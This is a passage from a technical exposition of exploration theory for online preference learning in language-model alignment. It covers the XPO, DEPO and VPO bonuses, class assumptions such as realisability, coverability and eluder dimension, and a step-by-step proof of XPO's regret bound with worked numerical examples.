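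The accompanying theorem bounds preference regret, which sums differences in the probability of beating the sampler's responses rather than differences in J. For a finite class 𝓡 of linear rewards, the bound is of order √T · log|𝓡| + e^(O(S)) · d√T, where S is an upper bound on the length of the parameter vector. A second version assumes that the comparisons cover every feature direction with average squared length at least γ, and replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) + √d/γ².

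This second version can improve on the first only by constants and logarithmic factors, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, so its average squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and γ is at most 1/d. The term √(dT/γ) is therefore at least d√T.

DEPO's practical objective also departs from the theory. It evaluates the bonus on stored responses, where the width is a fixed number inside the sigmoid. As printed, the term raises the probability of the sampler's responses, whereas XPO's bonus lowers the probability of the reference's. The width affects only the size of the gradient. The algorithm scales the typical width to about 0.02, which changes the sigmoid's slope by at most about 2%. At the start of training, a larger width slightly reduces the slope, so the least certain pairs get the weakest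 push from the bonus.

### Confidence sets and posterior sampling

An algorithm can be optimistic without a bonus by keeping a confidence set, which contains every reward function whose log loss is close to the minimum, and choosing the policy with the highest value under any reward function in the set. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* interprets VPO as this method with the constraint on the log loss turned into a penalty. The penalty is easier to implement because, as Cen and colleagues note, confidence intervals are extremely difficult to construct for large neural networks.

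Posterior sampling uses randomness instead of optimism to explore. In each round, the learner draws one reward function at random, with probability proportional to how plausible it is given the data, and follows the policy that is optimal for that function. The learner therefore tries an uncertain response whenever the drawn function assigns it a high reward. Exact sampling is impractical for a language model, but an ensemble of separately trained reward models can approximate it. This approximation requires fitting several reward models, which Zhang and colleagues designed SELM to avoid.

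## What must be assumed about the policy or reward class?

An exploration bonus can't help if the policy class contains no good policy, or if there are too many uncertain responses to try. Regret bounds therefore rest on assumptions about the class, and the theorem that Xie and colleagues prove for XPO shows what each one contributes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, XPO's final-policy gap after T rounds is at most

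(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log|Π| / T ).

The policy class Π must contain the optimal policy π⋆. V_max limits how far any policy in Π can depart from the reference policy, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C_cov, the coverability, measures how hard the class is to explore. The factor exp(2R_max) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and a later section covers it.

### Realisability

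A policy class is realisable if it contains π⋆, and a reward class is realisable if it contains the true reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. By the DPO identity, each policy π implies the reward β log(π/π_ref), so a policy class is realisable exactly when the class of rewards it implies is realisable.

The equivalence holds for one value of β at a time. In the example where the reference gives A 1% of the time, the optimal policy for β = 0.1 is not optimal at β = 1, so a policy class that contains only that policy and the reference is realisable at β = 0.1 but not at β = 1. A reward class that contains the true reward is realisable at every β.

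Realisability is useful only if the labels depend on the rewards in a known way. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, assume that the learner knows the link function, which turns a reward difference into a win probability, and that its slope stays above a positive constant over the possible differences. They show that if either condition fails, the labels may not determine the optimal policy.

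The slope matters because, without it, rewards with different optimal policies can produce the same labels. If an annotator always picks the better response, rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same labels as rewards of 0.1 and 0. With β = 0.1 and a reference that gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy gives the better response 99.995% of the time under the first pair of rewards and 73% under the second. The sigmoid of the Bradley-Terry model satisfies the condition, but its minimum slope is 0.197 for differences up to 1 and only 0.000045 for differences up to 10.

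### Bounded density ratios

XPO's theorem also requires every policy in Π to satisfy

|log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )| ≤ V_max / β

for every prompt and response. In other words, the reward that each policy implies must lie between −V_max and V_max. This excludes policies that give zero probability to a response the reference can produce, and policies that give positive probability to a response the reference never produces. Without the second exclusion, the learner could return the policy in Song and colleagues' example, which fits the labels perfectly and has an infinite KL penalty. With the bound in place, Xie and colleagues show that no policy in the class falls short of the optimum by more than 6V_max.

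The condition allows very large probability ratios when β is small. In the two-response example at β = 0.01, the ratio for A is 268,000, but V_max is only 0.375, which is β times the absolute value of B's log-ratio of −37.5. For log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β) for known features φ, Xie and colleagues expect V_max to be no larger than about R_max.

Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, adapt XPO to labels that are corrupted or have noise added for privacy. They call their bound on each implied reward slightly stronger than the condition in their offline theorem, which limits only the difference between two implied rewards. For log-ratios, the two conditions are almost equivalent. Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so some response has a ratio of at most 1 and some response has a ratio of at least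 1. If no two log-ratios differ by more than V_max/β, then none is further than that from zero.

### The size of the class

Labels are random, so a bad policy can fit them better than π⋆ by chance. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of informative labels for any one bad policy. The probability that it happens for at least one of |Π| policies is at most |Π| times as large, so the number of labels needed grows with log|Π|, which is 13.8 for a million policies and 27.6 for a trillion.

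Most classes have parameters that vary continuously, so |Π| is infinite. The covering number usually replaces it. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a chosen radius of one of them. Covering the numbers from 0 to 1 to within 0.01 takes 50 points. Covering d such parameters takes 50^d points, and the logarithm of that number is about 3.9d.

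A cover with a smaller radius needs more functions but leaves less error. Weng and colleagues note that the leftover error, summed over the data, is proportional to the radius times the number of labels. With T labels, a radius of 1/T therefore adds only a constant. For log-linear policies with d features, this choice replaces log|Π| with about d times a logarithmic factor. Without any limit on its size, the class could fit each prompt separately, so labels on one prompt would give no information about the next.

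### Coverability

A small class can still be hard to explore. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, the reference policy gives each equally often, and β = 0.1. One unknown response has reward 0.91 and the others have reward 0. The class consists of 1,000 candidates for the optimal policy, each of which gives a different response 90% of the time. The class is realisable, log|Π| is 6.9 and V_max is 0.68. But any comparison that leaves out the good response is equally likely to go either way, so a learner typically has to try hundreds of responses.

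Coverability captures this difficulty. For a single prompt, it is

C_cov = min over distributions μ of the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all π in Π and all responses y.

The coverage constants in earlier sections measured the same ratio with the reference in place of μ. Here μ can be the best possible distribution for the class, and the algorithm doesn't need to know it or sample from it.

The minimum is the sum, over responses, of the largest probability that any policy in the class gives each response. If no ratio exceeds C, then μ(y) is at least 1/C times the largest probability of y. Since μ sums to 1, C is at least the sum of these largest probabilities, and a μ proportional to them achieves equality. For example, suppose a class has two policies, which give two responses the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The largest probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the coverability is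 1.7, and the best μ is about (0.53, 0.47). If the reference is (0.999, 0.001), its worst ratio is 0.8/0.001 = 800. A guarantee based on the reference's coverage depends on this 800, while XPO's depends on the 1.7.

With many prompts, coverability is the average of the single-prompt values. It never exceeds the number of responses or the number of policies. It is also at most exp(V_max/β), because μ could be the reference itself. In the example with 1,000 responses, coverability and exp(V_max/β) are both 900, because no distribution covers that class better than the uniform reference. In the example where online DPO fails, coverability is at most 2 however small β is.

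### Eluder dimension and the sequential extrapolation coefficient

Coverability measures how differently the policies respond, but not whether a label on one response gives information about others. The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this second property for a class of functions. Chen and colleagues define it as follows for a tolerance τ.

A point is τ-independent of earlier points if the class contains two functions that differ by at least τ at that point but whose squared differences at the earlier points sum to at most τ². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is τ′-independent of those before it, for a single τ′ ≥ τ.

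For linear functions of d features, the dimension is at most of order d · log(1/τ), because each independent point must lie largely in a direction that the earlier points hardly covered. For the 1,000 reward functions in the example above, it is at least 999, because two functions that place the good response at different untried positions agree on everything tried so far.

The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) measures something similar for the responses that policies actually produce. Let δ_t(y, ỹ) be the error of policy π_t's implied reward on the difference between y and ỹ:

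δ_t(y, ỹ) = [ β log( π_t(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y) ] − [ β log( π_t(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ) ) − r(ỹ) ].

When the second response always comes from the reference, the SEC is the largest value, over all sequences π_1, …, π_T in Π, of

Σ_t ( average of δ_t with y from π_t )² / max( V_max², Σ_{i<t} average of δ_t² with y from π_i ).

The numerator is the policy's squared error on its own responses, and the denominator is the error it would have made on the earlier policies' responses. The ratio is small if the earlier data would already have revealed the error, and of order 1 if the policy fits that data well but is still wrong by about V_max on its own responses. The SEC roughly counts how many times the second case can occur. Other papers call it the eluder coefficient or the decoupling coefficient.

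Xie and colleagues prove that the SEC is at most of order C_cov · log T when the second response comes from a fixed policy. Their more general theorem uses the SEC in place of coverability. Neither coverability nor eluder dimension bounds the other in this way, as three classes with 1,000 responses and a uniform reference show.

| Class | Coverability | Eluder dimension of the rewards | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
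| One unknown response has reward 0.91, β = 0.1 | 900 | At least 999 | At most of order 900 · log T |
| The same rewards, β = 1 | 2.5 | At least 999 | At most of order log T |
| Responses evenly spaced on a circle, rewards linear in the two coordinates, β close to zero | Nearly 1,000 | Of order log(1/τ) | At most of order log T |

In the second class, the optimal policy gives the good response only 0.25% of the time, so failing to find it adds very little regret. The eluder dimension doesn't reflect this because it gives every response equal weight, however rarely a policy gives it. In the third class, each policy concentrates on a different response, but a few well-chosen comparisons are enough to determine the two parameters for all of them.

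Xie and colleagues also compute the SEC for two standard models in which a response consists of H steps. The tabular model has S states and A actions, and the value of each state-action pair is unrelated to the others. In the linear model, rewards and transitions are linear in d known features.

| Model | SEC, up to logarithms | log of class size, up to logarithms | Bound on the gap, without R_max · exp(2R_max) |
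|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | H·S·A | S·A | S·A · √(H/T) |
| Linear | d | d | d/√T |

With one prompt and 1,000 unrelated responses, the tabular bound is 1,000/√T, which drops to 1 only after a million labels. For text generated token by token, a state is all the text so far, so S is far too large for the tabular result to be useful.

### Why transitions must be deterministic

In text generation, the next state is the current text with the chosen token added, so only the prompt and the model's choices are random. XPO's theorem covers any problem with this property, even if the learner doesn't know the transitions beforehand. It doesn't cover an assistant whose next state depends on a user's reply or an unreliable tool.

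The restriction comes from the DPO identity. Let V⋆(s) be the best attainable value from state s, and let Q⋆(s, a) be the immediate reward of action a plus the expected V⋆ of the next state. At every step,

β log( π⋆(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s).

When each next state is deterministic, the V⋆ terms cancel in the sum over a whole response, leaving the total reward minus V⋆ of the prompt. This is the identity for complete responses. If the next state is random, its actual value can differ from the expected value, and the difference stays in the sum. The reward then has a random component that no policy's log-ratio can represent.

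Suppose an assistant can answer directly, for a reward of 1, or call a tool that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Calling the tool gives an average reward of 3, but an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers its result to the direct answer in only 48.8% of comparisons. The DPO loss depends only on how often the policy calls the tool. With unlimited labels, minimising this loss gives an implied reward difference of −0.05 between calling the tool and answering directly, when the correct value is +2. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that chooses each option half the time, the DPO policy calls the tool 38% of the time, while the optimal policy nearly always calls it.

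XPO's coverability is also defined over complete trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions. Methods that learn from rewards at each step can have guarantees based on coverage of individual state-action pairs, which is often much easier to achieve. For example, 20 yes-or-no decisions that are not recorded in the state give 40 such pairs but over a million trajectories. Xie and colleagues expect any method based on the DPO loss to need trajectory coverability, because that loss compares sums over whole responses and never isolates the error at one step. For language models the two versions coincide, because the final state already contains the whole response.

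### Methods that allow random transitions

Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues handle random transitions by modelling them separately from preferences.

Chen and colleagues assume that the true transition probabilities belong to one known class and the true preference probabilities to another. Their algorithm fits both by least squares and computes an uncertainty width for each. It keeps every policy that, given these widths, might still win at least half its comparisons against any other. From these it runs the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain. The regret, which they measure in win probability, is at most of order

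√( d_trans · H · T · log N_trans ) + √( d_pref · T · log N_pref ),

where each d is an eluder dimension and each N is a covering number. The method doesn't need a Bradley-Terry reward, only a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient.

Wang and colleagues instead convert preferences into rewards for an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, which handles the transitions under its own assumptions. They keep a set of reward functions consistent with the labels. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, they check whether all functions in the set nearly agree on the difference between its reward and that of a fixed reference trajectory. If so, they return that difference without collecting a new label. If not, they have annotators compare the two trajectories many times, estimate the difference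 from the win rate, and remove the functions inconsistent with this estimate.

A trajectory needs labels only if reward functions that fit the past data still disagree on it, so the eluder dimension of the reward class limits how often this happens. The number of labels therefore doesn't grow with the number of trajectories that the reinforcement learning algorithm uses. However, each uncertain trajectory needs many independent labels on the same pair, of order 25,000 with an eluder dimension of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and a minimum slope of 0.2. Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids this repetition by fitting rewards and transitions together. It needs fewer labels as the reward class grows, but the number also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

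Xie and colleagues describe the complexity measures in both papers as incomparable with their own, and in some cases more general. The extra generality about transitions is not useful for ordinary text generation.

### When the class does not contain the optimal policy

In practice no class is exactly realisable, so it matters how quickly the guarantees degrade. Weng and colleagues remark that when realisability fails, their proof gives an additional term that depends on the distance between π⋆ and the closest policy in the class. They don't specify the distance or derive the term, so the remark doesn't show how large the effect is.

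Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, derive such a term for a learner that observes numerical rewards. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the class. For a learner with an exploration bonus, they bound the regret by a constant times

(1/β) · [ D · log( |𝓡|T/δ ) + T·ζ² ],

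where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions and D is a version of the eluder dimension. The second part grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average gap never falls below about ζ²/β. The algorithm adds ζ to its bonus and so has to know it, although Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several candidate values and selecting among them.

The error appears squared because the objective is flat near its maximum. A policy that is optimal for a reward wrong by at most ζ falls short of the optimum by at most ζ²/(2β). With β = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0125. The shortfall is also at most 2ζ, which is the tighter bound when β is below ζ/4. At β = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the squared bound is 0.5 and the 2ζ bound is 0.2. The squared bound therefore offers no advantage in the small-β regime for which XPO was designed.

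Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work. With such feedback, the loss depends on which pairs the annotators compare as well as on what the class can represent, and ζ does not measure the effect of the choice of pairs. In Gopalan and colleagues' example with three responses and one parameter, the best policy in the class falls short of the optimum by 0.025, while the policy that DPO selects from the unbalanced labels falls short by 0.098, about four times as much.

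### What can be checked for a neural network

For a language model, Π is the set of policies that one architecture can represent with different weights. Developers can't test realisability directly because they don't know π⋆, but they can sometimes find evidence against it. If a larger network predicts fresh labels better than the best fit of a smaller one, the smaller class does not contain π⋆, unless training failed to find it. If the larger network predicts no better, the smaller class may still not contain π⋆.

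Xie and colleagues call V_max measurable and controllable in practice. The log-ratio of any given response is easy to compute, but the assumption covers every possible text and every policy in the class, so sampled responses give only a lower bound on V_max. In their experiment, they clip the log-ratios at ±500 with β = 0.1, which corresponds to V_max = 50. They clip only the exploration term, so the preference loss can still use larger ratios. With R_max = 1, raising V_max from 1 to 50 multiplies the number of labels in the theorem by 650.

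The size of the policy class is easy to bound, but the bound is too large to be useful. Eight billion 16-bit weights give log|Π| ≈ 89 billion. Even if every other factor in XPO's theorem were 1, the theorem's bound on the gap would stay above 1 for the first 89 billion labels. Many settings of the weights produce almost the same policy, so a covering number would be smaller, but computing it would require comparing networks on all possible texts.

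One can estimate a lower bound on coverability from k saved versions of a model by sampling responses from their equal mixture, dividing the largest of the k probabilities of each response by its probability under the mixture, and averaging these ratios. The average lies between 1 and k, and the coverability of the full class is at least as large. For long texts the average will usually be close to k, because small differences per token accumulate until different models almost never produce the same text. An upper bound is harder to obtain. With the clipping above, the general bound exp(V_max/β) is e^500, or about 10^217.

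Eluder dimension can be very large even for a single artificial neuron. In 100 dimensions, there are more than a million unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. A neuron that computes max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − 1/2), with w equal to one of these vectors, gives 1/2 on that vector and 0 on all the others. Finding w is therefore the same problem as finding the one good response among 1,000, but with over a million candidates, so the eluder dimension of this class is over a million. Some bounds avoid eluder dimension when β is not too small, as a later section explains. The SEC could be much smaller for the policies that training visits, but developers cannot compute it because its definition involves the true reward and a maximum over all sequences of policies.

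## How does the bonus lead to a regret bound?

To bound the regret of XPO, we bound the shortfall J(π⋆) − J(π_t) of each policy it uses. This is difficult because the shortfall depends on responses that annotators may never have compared. Xie and colleagues split the shortfall into an error that labels reduce and an error that the bonus reduces. The proof below is for a single prompt, but the same steps apply to averages over many prompts.

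### The regret decomposition

By the DPO identity, r(y) − β log( π⋆(y)/π_ref(y) ) has the same value for every response, and that value is J(π⋆). We can therefore average it over responses from any policy ν:

J(π⋆) = E_ν[ r(y) − β log( π⋆(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

The value of another policy π looks similar, but the average has to be over π's own responses:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

Subtract this from the line above, then add and subtract the average of β log(π/π_ref) over ν. The result is Lemma 3.1, the regret decomposition:

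J(π⋆) − J(π) = E[ δ_π(y, ỹ) ] − O(π), with y from π and ỹ from ν.

Here δ_π is the error from the definition of the SEC: the reward difference that π implies between y and ỹ, minus the true difference. Its average is the reward-prediction error of π. The other part is

O(π) = β · E_ν[ log π⋆(ỹ) − log π(ỹ) ].

O(π) is the amount by which we overestimate the optimal value if we replace π⋆ with π in the formula for J(π⋆). Xie and colleagues write it with the opposite sign.

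A policy that overestimates the optimal value therefore falls short by at most its prediction error, while one that underestimates it can fall short even with no prediction error. Both cases occur in the example where online DPO fails, with β = 0.01 and ν = π_ref. The "A-policy" in the table would be optimal if A had reward 1 and B had reward 1/2, and it nearly always answers A.

| True rewards of A and B | Policy | Prediction error | Overestimate | Shortfall |
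|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1/2 | Reference | 0 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 1/2 | A-policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | A-policy | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The reference's own samples don't reveal its mistake in the first row, but the A-policy's mistake in the third row affects nearly every comparison that policy generates, so the labels soon reveal it. The bonus steers the learner towards mistakes that can be corrected in this way.

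### From past errors to new errors

From here on, ν is the reference policy, as in XPO. Let N_t be the prediction error of π_t, which is an average over π_t's own responses. The labels available when the algorithm chooses π_t compare responses from earlier policies with responses from the reference. They limit a different quantity, the accumulated past error:

P_t = Σ_{i<t} E[ δ_t(y, ỹ)² ], with y from π_i and ỹ from π_ref.

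If π_t favours a response that no earlier policy produced, P_t can be zero while N_t is large. Coverability limits how often this can happen.

Let μ be the distribution that achieves the coverability C_cov, so π(y) ≤ C_cov · μ(y) for every policy π in Π. Let M(y) = C_cov · μ(y), and let S_t(y) be the sum of the probabilities that the policies before round t assigned to y. We call y unfamiliar in round t if S_t(y) < M(y), and familiar otherwise.

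Before the last round in which y is unfamiliar, the probabilities of y add up to less than M(y), and that round adds at most M(y). The total over the rounds in which y is unfamiliar is therefore at most 2M(y), and summing over responses gives at most 2C_cov. The rewards implied by π_t and by π⋆ both lie between −V_max and V_max, so no single error exceeds 4V_max. Unfamiliar responses therefore add at most 8 · V_max · C_cov to the sum of the N_t. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate policies, each favouring a different response, a response becomes familiar once its candidate has run for one round.

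For familiar responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds their contribution to N_t by

√( Σ_y π_t(y)² / S_t(y) ) · √P_t.

We need the sum of π_t(y)²/S_t(y) over rounds. Since π_t(y) ≤ M(y) ≤ S_t(y), each term is at most 2M(y) times the fraction π_t(y) / ( S_t(y) + M(y) ). This fraction lies between 0 and 1, where z ≤ 2 log(1 + z), so it is at most

2 · [ log( S_{t+1}(y) + M(y) ) − log( S_t(y) + M(y) ) ].

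When we add these up over rounds, everything cancels except the two ends, and at most 2 log(T + 1) remains. Proofs of this kind are called potential arguments, and the logarithm is the potential. Summing over responses gives 4 · C_cov · log(T + 1). Applying Cauchy-Schwarz once more, now across rounds, yields

Σ N_t ≤ √( 4 · C_cov · log(T + 1) · Σ P_t ) + 8 · V_max · C_cov.

Finally, the inequality ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2 separates the product under the square root. For any s > 0,

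Σ N_t ≤ (s/2) · Σ P_t + (2/s) · C_cov · log(T + 1) + 8 · V_max · C_cov.

The new errors are now bounded by past errors plus a cost that depends on coverability. The proof chooses s later.

### What the XPO loss minimises

The first policy is the reference, whose shortfall is at most 6V_max. For the later rounds, insert the last inequality into the decomposition. Apart from the coverability cost, each round contributes Ψ_t(π_t), where

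Ψ_t(π) = −O(π) + (s/2) · P_t(π),

and P_t(π) is the accumulated past error with π in place of π_t. The optimal policy has no prediction error and no overestimate, so Ψ_t(π⋆) = 0. If Π contains π⋆ and the algorithm chooses the policy in Π that minimises Ψ_t, then Ψ_t(π_t) is at most zero in every round. The regret would then be at most about 14 · V_max · C_cov, plus a term that vanishes as s grows. This limit does not depend on T, so the growth of the regret with √T comes entirely from sampling noise.

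No algorithm can compute Ψ_t, because it contains the true reward and π⋆. But the XPO loss estimates it. Multiplying that loss by β/(α(t − 1)) gives

β · (average of log π(ỹ_i)) + β/(α(t − 1)) · (DPO loss).

The average of log π over sampled reference responses estimates E_ref[ log π ]. Multiplied by β, this equals −O(π) plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The DPO loss, measured relative to the loss of π⋆, grows at least in proportion to P_t(π)/G², where

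G = 8 · (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max).

G is needed because the labels reveal errors in win probability, while P_t measures errors in reward. An error in the reward difference is at most G times the error it causes in the win probability. The XPO loss therefore weights P_t by about β/(αG²(t − 1)). Setting s = β/(αG²T) keeps the weight in Ψ_t below that value in every round.

The proof needs the bonus at this step because minimising the DPO loss alone keeps P_t small but does not bound −O(π_t), which is 0.375 per round for the reference policy in the table's first row. With the bonus included, a policy that underestimates the optimal value has a higher loss than π⋆ unless noise reverses the order.

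The exploration bonus is still needed when the reference policy has good coverage. The published version of the paper adds an example with K equally likely responses, where one has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The policy class contains only the reference and π⋆. For β below (log 2)/16 and K between 4 and exp(1/(8β)), online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for K/2 rounds, with constant probability. The coverability of this class is at most 2, so XPO's bound does not grow with K.

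### Sampling noise

Let Λ = log( |Π|T/δ ), where δ without a subscript is the allowed probability of failure. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every round from the second onwards satisfies

−O(π_t) + β · P_t / ( αG²(t − 1) ) ≤ βΛ/( α(t − 1) ) + V_max · √( Λ/(t − 1) ),

up to constants on the right. The term βΛ/(α(t − 1)) allows for a wrong policy fitting the random labels better than π⋆ does. The next section explains why log loss keeps this advantage small. The term with V_max arises because the bonus uses t − 1 sampled responses instead of an exact average over the reference.

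### Choosing α

Now add up the rounds. The sum of 1/(t − 1) is at most 1 + log T, and the sum of 1/√(t − 1) is at most 2√T. Substituting the value of s gives, up to constants,

The regret bound is Reg(T) ≤ (α/β) · G² · C_cov · T · log T + (β/α) · Λ · log T + V_max · √(TΛ) + V_max · C_cov.

A large α makes the learner spend too many rounds on policies that only look promising. A small α leaves it too long with a policy that noise happened to favour. The two terms containing α are equal when

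α = (β/G) · √( Λ / (C_cov · T) ),

and each is then G · √( C_cov · T · Λ ) · log T. The other two terms are no larger once T exceeds C_cov, and before that the bound is weaker than the 6V_max that holds for any policy in the class.

This proves Theorem 3.1. Suppose that Π contains π⋆ and satisfies the density-ratio condition. For any β > 0 and any T, run XPO with

α = c · β / ( (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) ) · √( log(|Π|T/δ) / (T · C_cov) ),

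where c is an absolute constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to another absolute constant, the best policy π̂ that XPO produces satisfies the bound from the previous section, here with its logarithmic factors:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

The theorem is about the final policy, but the proof bounds the average shortfall, so the regret is at most T times the right-hand side.

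The two-response example shows the same trade-off in α. Suppose first that A and B are equally good. By the earlier calculation, the bonus lowers the A-policy's total loss by 37.5α per round, and each comparison of A with B raises it by 0.031. In the long run, these effects balance when XPO uses the A-policy in a fraction 37.5α/0.031 ≈ 1,200α of the rounds. Each such round adds 0.125 to the regret, so the total over T rounds is about 150αT.

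Suppose instead that A is better. Unlucky labels can still make the reference look more plausible, but the probability that the likelihood ratio in its favour ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the ratio stays below 20, the accumulated bonus outweighs the unlucky labels after at most log 20/(37.5α), or 0.08/α, rounds. Each round at the reference adds 0.375 to the regret, so the total is at most about 0.03/α.

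The two amounts are equal at α = 0.014/√T, where each is about 2.1√T. For 10,000 rounds, α is 0.00014 and the regret is about 210 in either case. If A is better, online DPO has a 93% chance of never sampling it in 10,000 rounds, in which case its regret is 3,750.

In general, the right α depends on T, C_cov, V_max and R_max, and the developer has to set it before training. If α is ten times too large or too small, the sum of the two balanced terms is about five times larger, and the theorem guarantees the same gap only with about 25 times as many labels.

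### What each factor means for the number of labels

Setting the bound equal to a target gap ε and solving for T gives, up to logarithmic factors,

T ≈ (V_max + R_max)² · exp(4R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε².

| Factor | Where the proof needs it | Effect on the number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| exp(4R_max) | Converting win-probability errors to reward errors | About 55 times as many for each extra unit of R_max |
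| (V_max + R_max)² | The same conversion | Four times as many if both double |
| C_cov | Replacing new errors with past errors | Twice as many if it doubles |
| log\|Π\| | Ruling out policies that fit the labels by chance | Twice as many if the number of policies is squared |
| 1/ε² | Balancing the two terms in α | Four times as many if the target gap halves |

A later section covers whether the exponential dependence on R_max can be avoided. β does not appear in the formula, but it affects V_max, C_cov and which policies Π must contain.

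In the two-response example, V_max is 0.375 and C_cov is at most 2 for every small β. With R_max = 1 (the smallest value the conversion step allows), δ = 0.05 and the absolute constant set to 1, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 1/8 after about 100 million labels. The proposition on online DPO's failure covers that many rounds only when β is below about 0.0065, so at β = 0.01 the theorem does not prove that XPO is faster than online DPO. XPO would do far better on this problem than its bound guarantees, since the bonus breaks the tie after one round.

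Because β does not appear explicitly in the bound, the theorem can also give a guarantee for reward without the KL penalty. The average reward of π̂ is at least J(π̂), since a KL divergence is never negative. For any policy π′ whose KL divergence from the reference is D, the best attainable value is at least the average reward of π′ minus βD, so π̂ earns at least the average reward of π′ minus βD minus the gap. With β = 1/√T, the penalty βD shrinks as fast as the main part of the bound, provided that V_max and C_cov stay moderate. A bound containing exp(1/β) would grow as exp(√T) for this choice of β, which would make it useless.

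### Fewer updates with larger batches

XPO as stated refits the policy after every label, which is impractical for a language model. Xie and colleagues also analyse a version that collects K labels from each policy before updating. After T updates, its final-policy gap is at most, up to constants,

V_max · C_cov / T + (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / (KT) ).

The total number of labels, KT, stays of order 1/ε², but the number of updates falls to order 1/ε. With V_max = 1, C_cov = 10 and a target of ε = 0.1, this is about 100 updates, up to constants. Larger batches cannot reduce the term V_max · C_cov / T, which comes from unfamiliar responses, because more labels on one policy's responses give little information about responses that it rarely produces.

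### The version with the SEC

Coverability enters the proof only in the step from past errors to new errors. The more general theorem makes that step with the SEC. By definition, the SEC bounds the sum over rounds of the ratio N_t² / max( V_max², P_t ). Calling this ratio I_t and applying ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2 in each round gives

N_t ≤ I_t/(2s) + (s/2) · ( V_max² + P_t ).

The rest of the proof is almost unchanged. With α = c · β / ( (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) ) · √( log(|Π|T/δ) · log T / (T · SEC) ), the final-policy gap is at most, up to constants,

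(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( SEC · log(|Π|T/δ) · log T / T ).

Since the SEC is at most of order C_cov · log T, this theorem implies the coverability theorem. It can be much stronger when labels on some responses give information about others. For the 1,000 responses on a circle in the previous section, it reduces the number of labels by a factor of several hundred.

For the linear model with H steps, the previous section's table uses the SEC bound of d from the 2024 preprint by Xie and colleagues. The published version gives dH, which multiplies the bound on the gap by √H. The two SEC bounds are equal when H = 1, where a whole response counts as one action.

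### Why the second response comes from a fixed policy

The decomposition measures the error of π_t on pairs with one response from π_t and one from ν. The proof compares the probability of such a pair with its total probability in earlier rounds. If ν is fixed, this ratio is

π_t(y) · ν(ỹ) / Σ_{i<t} π_i(y) · ν(ỹ) = π_t(y) / Σ_{i<t} π_i(y).

The terms from the second sampler cancel, so the proof depends only on whether the earlier data cover the first response. The second sampler can use any fixed distribution ν, not only the reference policy, as long as the bonus uses responses from the same ν.

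The argument fails if the algorithm draws both responses from π_t. If ν = π_t, both responses in the decomposition have the same distribution and the prediction error is zero. The decomposition then only restates that the shortfall is β · KL(π_t ‖ π⋆). If ν stays fixed in the decomposition but the algorithm draws both labelled responses from π_t, the past comparisons may contain almost no responses like those from ν.

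The general theorem lets the second sampler change during training, provided that it depends only on the policies so far. Xie and colleagues give the example of drawing the second response from a policy chosen uniformly at random from the current and earlier ones. The bonus can then reuse responses already sampled from those policies. However, they bound the SEC by coverability only for a fixed sampler. If the sampler changes, the probabilities of the second response no longer cancel, and older pairs may rarely contain the kind of response that the sampler now produces. The theorem still holds in terms of the SEC, but it is useful only if one can bound the SEC another way.

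### Comparison with VPO's bound

Cen and colleagues prove their √T bound for VPO with the same decomposition, written in terms of rewards. Let r_t be the learned reward in round t and J(r, π) the value of π under reward r. The shortfall of π_t is then

[ J⋆(r) − J⋆(r_t) ] + [ J(r_t, π_t) − J(r, π_t) ].

If both rewards are shifted so that they average zero over responses from ν, the difference between the optimal values equals −O(π_t), and the remaining difference is the prediction error on pairs of responses from π_t and ν.

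Because the reward is linear, past errors can be related to new ones. The prediction error is the inner product of the parameter error with the average feature vector of π_t's responses. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result, shows that these average vectors can point in a poorly explored direction only about d times, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features. Therefore, d replaces coverability.

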